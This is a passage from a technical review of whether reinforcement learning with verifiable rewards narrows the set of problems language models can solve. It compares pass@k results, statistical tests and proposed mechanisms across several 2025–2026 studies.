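They found the same trend in code. Code-R1 started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions, and was then trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. The researchers tested it on LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. They tested the larger DeepCoder-14B only on LiveCodeBench because of the cost. They also list which problems Code-R1 and its base model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The two models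 solved 19 of the same problems, the base model alone solved 4, and Code-R1 alone solved 1. Five flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time, so this list alone is weak evidence.

The trained models gave less varied responses, which could put them at a disadvantage when sampled at the same temperature as the base model. Yue and colleagues therefore raised a trained model's temperature until its choice of tokens was as uncertain as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

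Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed clearly ahead of its base model as k increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add ways of reasoning the base model lacked. The result also shows that pass@k at large k doesn't automatically favor the base model.

### How the scores change during training

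Public models differ in many ways, so Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 other problems from the collection. The table shows the results in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
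|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the new problems, pass@1 rose by 15 points in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 more points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Stopping this run at step 150 would have kept most of the pass@1 gain on new problems and avoided most of the pass@256 loss.

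A comparison of six algorithms on the same problems gives less support to the claim that base models always score higher at large k. At k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three scored higher and three lower. GRPO's scores are identical to those in the table after 150 steps, so these models had probably trained too briefly to show the later decline.

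The best of the six reached a pass@1 of 28.1% on the new problems, while the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Yue and colleagues treat this 41-point gap as a measure of how far current training falls short of the base model's potential.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being correct at least once in 1,024 attempts.

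In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such lucky answers explain why base models appear to catch up. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are both correct.

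Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10 of 1,000 attempts, but its reasoning is sound in only one of those 10. Its pass@100 is about 0.65, while its CoT-Pass@100 is 0.10.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO. There was too much reasoning to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each attempt several times. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

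The other benchmarks support the argument less. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model already solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts, so training could improve little. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap with a different trained model, the DAPO model showed no improvement even when measured by CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't prepare it for physics problems and answers in other forms.

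CoT-Pass@K is also only as reliable as its judge. Wen and colleagues report that the judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same attempt. They therefore give results for three standards: approval in at least one check, in most checks, or in all of them. They also confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky answers don't account for everything the base models solve at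 large k. Lucky answers also can't explain the results for code, where guesses almost never pass.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the answer favors sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of the attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The mean reward is then 0.26, and in a large group GRPO gives the sound attempts an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36. The proof covers only problems on which some attempts pass and others fail. It shows why a model's reasoning on those problems should improve, but not that the model will solve problems it previously always failed.

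### Longer training and richer rewards

Another possibility is that the runs behind these results were too short and too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued this in *ProRL* (2025), where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on several kinds of problems. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. In a later test, described below, the same model still fell behind its base model on competition mathematics.

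The clearest case of training that raises both pass@1 and pass@k comes from a different task. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications in the proof language Lean. These specifications state precisely what a program must do. They first trained Qwen3.8-27B on 19,500 examples, then used the result as the base model for reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7% and pass@4 from 40.7% to 84.3%.

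The trained model solved more problems in 8 attempts (88.2%) than the base model did in 256 (85.7%). With 256 attempts each, the trained model solved 33 problems that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the trained model didn't, which puts the trained model's pass@256 at 96.3%. Because pass@k can't fall as k rises, the trained model must have led at every k from 8 to 256.

This result contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 256 attempts, but the reward wasn't binary. Specifications earned partial credit according to the stage at which they failed, from formatting and compiling to tests and a review by other language models. In 37% of the groups for this task, no attempt passed every stage, so a binary reward would have provided no signal. The graded reward distinguished between attempts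 in about 88% of those groups. The model also practiced repairing failed attempts using error messages. *AuxSpec* therefore shows that reinforcement learning can achieve this result with richer feedback, but not whether pass/fail verdicts alone would have been enough.

### Distinguishing a crossover from noise

Most of the evidence for crossovers is two curves that visibly cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that curves can cross by chance, because a different selection of problems would have given somewhat different curves. Separate error bars at each k don't settle whether a crossing is due to chance, because a crossover is a claim about at least two values of k at once, and the scores at neighboring values come from the same attempts.

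Yang therefore subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on each problem and averages the differences over all problems. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some problems being hard for both models. To see how much the average depends on the selection of problems, Yang recalculates the difference curve 4,000 times, each time giving every problem a new random weight that is the same at every k. This yields a confidence band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

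Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models with common response limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. Six of the nine visibly fell behind their base models, starting at k between 25 and 74. Only the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion, with its band dropping less than 0.1 points below zero at k = 114.

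Even this result could be a false alarm. If none of the nine models had a real crossover, nine independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a standard correction for multiple tests, none of the models showed a statistically significant crossover.

The test often misses a small loss, so some of the visible crossovers may still be real. For ProRL with a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang estimates that the test would detect the loss only 21% of the time with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts per problem. For DeepScaleR, with about a million attempts in total, the test would detect the loss 88% of the time if the attempts were spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if they were spread over 1,000.

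The nine models include the four from SimpleRL-Zoo that Yue and colleagues had tested. On Yang's problems, the three Qwen2.5 base models in that group led by 1.7 to 2.5 points at k = 128. Yang didn't retest Minerva, the benchmark with the 9-point lead.

### Response limits

The limit on response length can change the outcome of a comparison between a base model and a model trained from it. Cut-off responses count as failures, and base models often write longer responses, so a low limit lowers their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three length limits.

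| Limit, tokens | Cut-off responses, base model | Cut-off responses, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1, points | Lead at the largest k, points | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | established |

Much of DeepScaleR's apparent lead at the 8,000-token limit came from the base model running out of tokens before it finished. The crossover appeared only when the limit was high enough for both models to finish.

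A token limit can also bias the comparison against trained models. On 542 short programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had a higher pass@1 than their base model, and the results did not establish a loss for either at larger k. A limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 61% to 82% of their responses and 50% of the base model's. Both trained models then scored lower than the base model at every k up to 64.

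For a fairer test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that didn't appear in DeepScaleR's training data. Two pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters and two pairs with 7 billion made 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1, points | Lead at k = 128, points | Where the trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between k = 11 and k = 61 |
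| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no loss observed |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no loss established |

Both smaller models had a crossover that met the criterion. The remaining cut-off responses can't explain the smaller models' losses, because those responses came mostly from the base model and would have lowered its score. Of the two larger models, AceReason-Nemotron stayed ahead of its base model throughout, and Skywork-OR1 ended practically level with its own. Two models of each size are too few to show that larger models avoid the loss, especially since their developers also used different training data and methods.

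### Controlled runs with up to 4,096 attempts

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on the same 8,000 problems, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 attempts and, in one run, a weaker KL penalty. The fifth used supervised training on 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions.

The evaluation used 3,000 new problems. Each model first made 256 attempts at every problem. Yang then drew 4,096 fresh attempts from each model for the 700 problems that at least one model had solved no more than 8 times. All the models had solved the other 2,300 often enough that those problems would hardly affect the difference in pass@k at larger k.

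| Training method | First k with a lower score than the base model | Difference from the base model at k = 4,096, in problems out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −14 |
| Supervised training | never | +24 |

All four GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. At k = 1, the GRPO model with groups of 8 led by 23 points and the supervised model by only 12, but the supervised model kept its lead as k grew. The distilled model in the comparison by Yue and colleagues also kept its lead. Like the supervised model, it learned from solutions it hadn't written itself.

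The losses are small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points, and not all of them are certain. Only the crossover with groups of 8 met Yang's criterion, and at k = 4,096 the confidence bands of all four GRPO models included zero. The agreement between the four runs is also weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because all of them were compared with the same set of attempts by the base model. If the base model had been lucky on a few hard problems, all four would have appeared worse than it.

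The runs were also short. DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many updates, and their losses on the competition problems were several times larger. But they also used a different base model and different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

### What pass@k can show about new ability

A model will probably solve a problem within k attempts if its success probability per attempt is well above 1/k, and probably fail if it is well below. A score at k = 256 therefore gives little information about problems that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts. Yang demonstrated this by using the first 256 attempts to predict the scores at k = 4,096. The best estimates predicted that GRPO with groups of 4 would score above the base model and that supervised training would score below it, and both predictions were wrong. In 256 attempts, a model will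 usually fail every time whether its success probability on a problem is 0.001 or 0.00001. In 4,096 attempts, its chance of at least one pass is 98% in the first case and 4% in the second.

Lists of problems that only one model solved are also partly due to luck. If two models each have a 0.005 probability of solving a problem on any given attempt, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each makes 128 attempts.

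A trained model can have a lower pass@k than its base model and still solve problems the base model didn't, because pass@k shows only the net change. DeepScaleR's base model solved 33 competition problems that DeepScaleR never solved in 128 attempts, but DeepScaleR solved 12 that its base model never did. The net loss of 21 problems is the 2-point drop in the table.

A high pass@k for the base model also doesn't prove that it already had the ability in any useful sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually form a correct solution if k were astronomically large. They consider k = 128 or 1,024 realistic because evaluators can feasibly run that many attempts. Suppose training raises a success probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The base model could already produce the solution, but it would have only about a 1% chance of doing so in 1,024 attempts. Some researchers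 would call this change sharpening and others would call it a new ability because they define the terms differently, so measuring pass@k can't resolve the disagreement.

The *Manufactoria* puzzles come closest to a clear case of training adding a new ability, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving nearly every one. The model may always have had a tiny chance of success, but detecting it would have taken far more attempts. The training relied on partial credit, as with *AuxSpec*.

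## Why training can reduce the range of solved problems

In theory, training with a binary reward and a KL penalty should raise the probability of success on every problem that the base model sometimes solves. Any drop in pass@k must therefore come from ways that real training differs from this ideal. Researchers have blamed small groups of sampled answers, repeated reinforcement of common solutions, parameters shared across problems, falling entropy and the lack of a KL penalty. The evidence is strongest for shared parameters, because trained models have stopped solving some problems that were not in their training data.

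### The ideal case

Suppose a trainer maximizes the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the base model, and the model can represent any probability distribution. The best possible model is then the one that Bae and colleagues used in their argument for medium difficulty. With π₀ as the base model, it is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z = 1 − p + p · e^(1/b) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any model π, substituting this definition into the objective gives

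average reward − b · KL(π ‖ π₀) = b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so no other model scores as high as π*.

If q is the new success probability, dividing the total probability of passes under π* by that of failures gives

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/b) · p / (1 − p)

With b = 0.25, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 55. The probability of solving the odd-numbers problem would rise from 0.17 to 0.92, and the problem that Codex solved with probability 0.005 would rise to 0.22. The chance of solving the harder one within 100 attempts would rise from 0.39 to practically 1. The probability of each passing response increases by the same factor, so if the base model writes one correct program twice as often as another, the ideal model does too.

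The success rate rises on every problem with p between 0 and 1, and so does pass@k for every k. Trainers often use a much smaller b, such as 0.001, for which the factor e^(1/b) has 435 digits. The ideal model would then solve almost everything that its base model could solve. Real runs stop far short of this ideal, estimate each update from a few attempts, and use one set of parameters for all problems.

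### Rare solutions that no group contains

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a pass. If the problem comes up ten times during training, there is a 92% chance that all 80 attempts fail and GRPO never gets a signal from it. Yang cites a 2026 paper by Zhou that attributes crossovers to rare correct attempts of this kind.

A group of attempts that all fail leaves the model unchanged. This explains why the model doesn't get better at the problem, but something else must lower its probability of solving it.

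If missed solutions were the main cause, sampling larger groups of attempts should reduce the loss of solved problems. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The run with 32 attempts lasted only 220 steps and had not converged. Since pass@256 kept falling as their main run went on, the shorter training may account for some of the improvement.

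In Yang's controlled runs, groups of 16 attempts per problem did no better than groups of 4. But 98% of the time, a group of 16 still misses a solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts. Neither experiment used groups large enough to rule out the explanation that training loses rare solutions because it seldom samples them.

### Reinforcing the solutions that are already common

Training can also fail to make a rare correct solution more likely even when a group contains it. Suppose a model writes correct program A with probability 0.30 and correct program B with probability 0.02, and spreads the rest over many wrong programs. In the simplest case, each program has its own parameter. One gradient step of size 1 on the success probability raises A's probability from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowers B's from 0.020 to 0.019. The model samples A more often, so A gets more of the reinforcement.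 Because the probabilities must sum to 1, A's gain comes partly at B's expense. In the ideal model, both probabilities would have risen by the same factor.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for this effect in theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean accepts only complete and correct proofs. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than its base model when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when both had several hundred.

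For the first 800 training theorems, He et al. ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the base model. They found that training usually made correct proofs more likely if they were already likely, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. They call this rank bias. A proof's probability also depends on its length and wording, so the least likely proof in a group doesn't necessarily contain the rarest idea.

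GRPO's objective doesn't reward likely proofs more than rare ones, so the researchers suspect that the bias toward likely proofs comes from the optimization process. They tested this by using each batch for two or three rounds of updates instead of one. The first round pushes the likely proofs to the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so later rounds act mostly on the rarer ones. This raised the share of theorems solved when the model had many attempts. These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, but that penalty alone hardly improved on the base model, so the gain came from the extra rounds. The extra rounds also doubled or tripled the time spent on updates, and using four rounds made training unstable.

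### Training on only passes or only fails

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues separated the effects of rewarding passes and penalizing failures. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version learned only from passing attempts and another only from failing ones. They then sampled 256 attempts per problem on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

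Pass-only training improved pass@1, but its pass@k was lower than the base model's once k exceeded 8. Fail-only training reached a similar pass@1 to the other methods, and its pass@256 was about equal to or higher than the base model's. PPO and GRPO, which use both passing and failing attempts, generally had a lower pass@256 than the base model.

Rewarding a correct program can make other correct programs less likely, while penalizing an incorrect one can make them more likely. Suppose the model can begin a program with token A (probability 0.5), token B (0.3) or token C (0.2), and that A and B both lead to correct programs. If the model samples A and passes, the update changes the output scores of A, B and C in proportion to +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, so B's score falls even though B also leads to a correct program. If the model samples C and fails, the changes are in proportion to +0.10, +0.06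 and −0.16, so the scores of A and B both rise.

With unlimited attempts, however, the two kinds of training would be the same. The probabilities of passing and failing sum to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. The difference that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from the limited number of attempts, from using each batch for several updates, or from other details of the implementation.

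Limited sampling can reduce variety even on a problem that the model always solves. Suppose the model writes two correct programs, A and B, equally often, and a group contains five As and three Bs. Pass-only training makes A more likely and B less likely, so A is more likely to be in the majority next time. Over many groups, the model can by chance end up writing one program almost every time. Fail-only training makes no update here because nothing failed, and GRPO makes none because all the rewards are equal. When a group contains both passes and failures, though, GRPO also reinforces whichever passing programs were sampled.

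Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its optional long reasoning phase switched off. GRPO and fail-only training improved pass@k at every k up to 64, and on MATH they brought the model close to its results with the reasoning phase on. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 93.9% and a pass@64 of 98.2%. Pass-only training didn't improve the model and clearly reduced its pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023. Reinforcing passes while also penalizing failures therefore doesn't always reduce pass@k, at least when the model already has a strong ability that its current way of answering doesn't use.

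### Parameters shared across problems

Replacing program B with program A doesn't reduce pass@k on the problem where it happens, because pass@k depends only on the total success probability, which rose from 0.32 to 0.36 in the earlier example. But losing B matters if another problem can be solved only with B's method.

He et al. built a small simulation in which training reduced the range of solved problems. A network sees ten numbers and chooses one of 128 actions. Each action has a hidden score for those numbers and passes if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers trained the network with GRPO at a threshold of 1, which many actions reach, and its success rate at that threshold rose for every number of attempts tested. But when they tested it at thresholds of 4 and 5, which far fewer actions reach, pass@32 fell during training. The binary reward was the same for a score of 1 as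 for a score of 5, so training did nothing to preserve the actions needed to pass at the higher thresholds.

In a language model, the same parameters serve every problem. If a trainer takes a small step of size η to raise p₁, the success probability of problem 1, the effect on problem 2 is approximately

change in p₂ ≈ η · (∇p₁ · ∇p₂)

The product is positive if both problems benefit from the same parameter changes and negative if they conflict. For a single problem, it is the squared length of ∇p, which can't be negative. Liu (2026) uses this kind of argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* to prove that if every problem had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient, no success probability would ever fall, so a crossover would be impossible.

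Rarely solved problems are especially vulnerable to such conflicts. Problems of medium difficulty produce groups with both passes and failures almost every time they are used in training, so they keep changing the shared parameters. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts almost never produces an update that could reverse the damage. Yang cites 2025 research by Nguyen and colleagues that also points to such interference.

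DeepScaleR's crossover on competition problems supports the explanation. Those problems were not in its training data, so its losses on them must come from updates on other problems, rather than from missed passes or repeated reinforcement on the same problems. The experiment doesn't show which other problems were responsible. In the training run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@256 also fell more on new problems than on the training problems, as one would expect if a training problem's own updates offset some of the interference.

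### Falling entropy

The entropy of the model's token choices usually falls during RLVR because training raises the probability of tokens that appear in passing attempts. If a model becomes almost certain of a wrong approach, 256 attempts may repeat the same mistake. Low entropy does no harm on problems where the model is certain of a correct approach.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, fail-only training kept entropy close to the base model's, pass-only training lowered it quickly, and PPO and GRPO lowered it gradually. The methods that kept entropy higher also had higher pass@256. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that entropy was the cause, since whatever makes a model abandon rare solutions also lowers its entropy.

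Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this meant going from 0.6 to 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The gap between the two models at large k remained, so they concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

Adjusting the temperature can't fully undo what training has changed. Suppose training has made a crucial token 10,000 times less likely than the model's favorite. At a temperature of 0.9, the model would still choose it only about once for every 28,000 times it chose the favorite. Setting the temperature to match the average entropy spreads probability over many tokens unrelated to the abandoned approach. In a simulated example by Liu, the entropy of the model's choice of strategy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy of its tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27.

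In controlled runs, Yang measured variety by counting the different final answers a model gave to each problem. The base model averaged 18.2, the supervised model 8.6, and the GRPO models between 4.0 and 4.4. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model up to 4,096 attempts, so a model can lose more than half of its different answers without the base model overtaking it. Many of the lost answers were presumably wrong.

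### The KL penalty

Crossovers occur even with a KL penalty, which might help the trained model keep its base model's abilities. Three experiments that varied the strength of the penalty had different results.

| Experiment | Change in the KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | from 0 to 0.001 | similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Yang, mathematics | from 0.001 to 0.0001 | fell behind the base model at k = 216 instead of 214 |
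| He and colleagues, theorem proving | from 0.02 to 0.10 | prevented the decline at large k, but brought little gain over the base model |

The penalty's form helps explain why small coefficients gave no protection. Suppose a model stops producing a correct solution that had probability 0.02 and spreads that probability proportionally over its other responses. The KL divergence from the base model is then −log(0.98), or about 0.02. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by only about 0.00002. Trainers also usually estimate the divergence from sampled attempts, which rarely contain the solution that is disappearing.

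A penalty coefficient of 0.10 is strong enough to hold the model closer to its base. But the rarest correct proofs still didn't become more likely in that run, so the penalty prevented damage without correcting the rank bias. This doesn't explain why pass@128 fell when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, though that drop comes from a single comparison and may not be typical.

### Two problems with the same success rate

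Yang found that the data don't fit a simple rule that sharpening might suggest, in which problems above a certain success probability get easier and those below it get harder. ProRL's base model passed 14 of 128 attempts at each of two AIME 2024 problems. After training, ProRL passed 105 of 128 at one and none at the other. Chance doesn't explain the gap. When Yang split ProRL's attempts in half, the first problem had 53 and 52 passes, and the second had none in either half.

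Training raised the average success probability on these two problems from 0.11 to 0.41, but the trained model solved only one of them within 128 attempts, whereas the base model had solved both. If both probabilities had reached 0.41, the trained model would almost certainly have solved both problems. The average can therefore improve even when the model solves fewer problems at large k.

This kind of divergence was common. On the 1,060 competition problems, 38% of ProRL's results fell outside the range around the average trend that should contain 95% of results if sampling noise were the only cause. Yang then recalculated the results as if all problems with the same starting probability had improved by their average amount. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51. The divergence also appeared in tests on code and after supervised training, without always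 producing a crossover.

The loss at large k came from a small share of the problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems (3.1%). Across the pairs of models with a crossover, the share ranged from 1.8% to 3.1%. Yang reports that removing these problems eliminated every crossover. This result was guaranteed at the largest k, because the removed problems were defined as the ones that the base model solved and the trained model didn't.

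Luck again accounts for some of the 33, since a model with a 1-in-128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. ProRL's figure is not far above what chance would produce.

The responses are better evidence of a real change. More than 99% of the attempts at the lost problems ended normally with a final answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had rejected. On the lost competition problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts, compared with 32% on similarly difficult problems that the model could still solve. About half the time, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. In an earlier test of ProRL with a 16,000-token limit, the share was 88%. Of the 22 lost problems in that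 test, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts at each.

Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution by the base model, varying how much of the solution it was given. Yang could do this for nine of the persistently lost problems, and ProRL attempted each one 32 times at every length.

| Tokens of the correct solution provided | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| up to 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
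| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 |

Even when the model was given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, which was nearly all of it, only 17% of attempts succeeded, and the model never solved five of the problems. A bad first step can't be the whole explanation, because the model returned to the wrong answer from a correct path. On one olympiad problem, it answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, while the correct answer is 179/250. In its reasoning, it identified the overlap it had to account for, but then wrote that the initial calculation might be right after all.

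Yang suggests that GRPO amplifies the most common wrong answer when a group contains no pass. This can't happen directly, because all the advantages in such a group are zero. It would have to come from updates on other problems, which might, for example, make the model favor its most likely answer in general.

A generalized version of the ideal model shows why this tendency would affect two equally difficult problems differently. Suppose training also squares every base probability before rescaling. On both problems, the language model gives one correct response with probability 0.2. On the first, 80 wrong responses each have probability 0.01, and squaring raises the success probability to 0.83. On the second, a single wrong response has probability 0.8, and squaring lowers the success probability to 0.06. The reward then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on both problems.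 The usual training objective doesn't square probabilities, so this generalized version describes the observed pattern but doesn't prove that training works this way.

### Does every gain have a price?

Liu's October 2026 paper is subtitled "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". The theorem behind this claim applies to a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, each of which solves each problem with a fixed probability. Training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, and the model uses the same mix for every problem.

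Liu adds two assumptions:

- **Exclusive specialization:** for each strategy, there are some problems that only this strategy can solve.
- **Fine coverage:** the problems with the lowest success probability can be solved only by strategies whose average success over all problems is below the base model's pass@1.

Suppose algebra always solves eight of ten problems and never the other two, while listing all the cases always solves those two and no others. The base model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts and lists the cases in the rest, so its pass@1 is 0.56 and its pass@100 is practically 1. If training raises the use of algebra to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 0.80, but pass@100 falls to 0.82.

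Under the first assumption, every increase in pass@1 lowers the success probability of at least one problem, because using one strategy more means using another less, and some problems can be solved only with the strategy that is used less. A rule that prevented any such loss would therefore also prevent any gain in pass@1. The second assumption ensures that the loss reaches the hardest problems, so the pass@k curves from before and after training must cross at some large enough k.

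The first assumption requires more than each strategy being the best at something. In Liu's example with three problems, one specialized strategy succeeds 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, and another succeeds 90%, 100% and 50% of the time. A third strategy succeeds 96%, 96% and 100% of the time. Moving equal amounts of probability from the first two strategies to the third raises pass@1 without lowering success on any problem.

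Models without a crossover don't contradict the theorem. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 128, but the theorem allows the crossover to come later, or not at all if the second assumption is false. AceReason solved 22 problems that its base model hadn't, but failed to solve 14 that the base model had. This is consistent with a model losing individual problems without a crossover, though luck may again explain some of the 14. The theorem covers only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't apply to the supervised model that led up to k = 4,096. *AuxSpec* succeeded because of graded rewards and practice at repairing errors, which the simplified model also leaves out.

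These cases count against the subtitle as a general statement about RLVR. Liu tested the theorem on simulated strategies and trained no language model. The only data from a real model are results that Zhou had already published for Qwen2.5-7B. On Omni-MATH, the GRPO-trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and by 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH-500, the base model did not overtake it at any k up to 256. The theorem is compatible with both results, so they provide little support for it. A real test would have to identify a model's strategies and show that some problems depend on only one of them.

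The simplified model also leaves out two ways training could improve pass@1 without reducing the range of solved problems. A language model can get better at carrying out a strategy, for example by making fewer arithmetic errors. It can also learn which strategy suits which problem. If the model in the example used algebra 99% of the time on the eight algebra problems and listed the cases 99% of the time on the other two, its pass@1 would be 0.99 and its pass@100 would still be practically 1.

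## Training objectives that reward success in several attempts

RLVR normally maximizes average pass@1, so a lower success rate on a problem the model rarely solves is outweighed by a slightly larger gain on one it solves half the time. Other objectives, such as pass@k or the logarithm of the success probability, discourage this tradeoff. They use the same binary verdicts from the same checker and change only how much each problem's update counts. Training for pass@k has usually raised pass@k by several points, but in some experiments it also lowered pass@1 by two to four points.

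### How much each problem counts

For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p, and the gradient of log p is ∇p / p. Both point in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1, which is ∇p, and differ from it only in the weight multiplying ∇p. The table gives these weights for k = 8, along with the weight for GRPO's arcsine objective.

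| Objective | Weight | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 89 |

Pass@8 gives almost no weight to a problem with p = 0.5 because the model already solves it within eight attempts 99.6% of the time. The weight is above 1 only for problems with p below about 0.26, and it never exceeds 8. The log-likelihood weight has no upper limit and reaches 1,000 at p = 0.001. It never falls below 1, so solved problems still have some influence on training.

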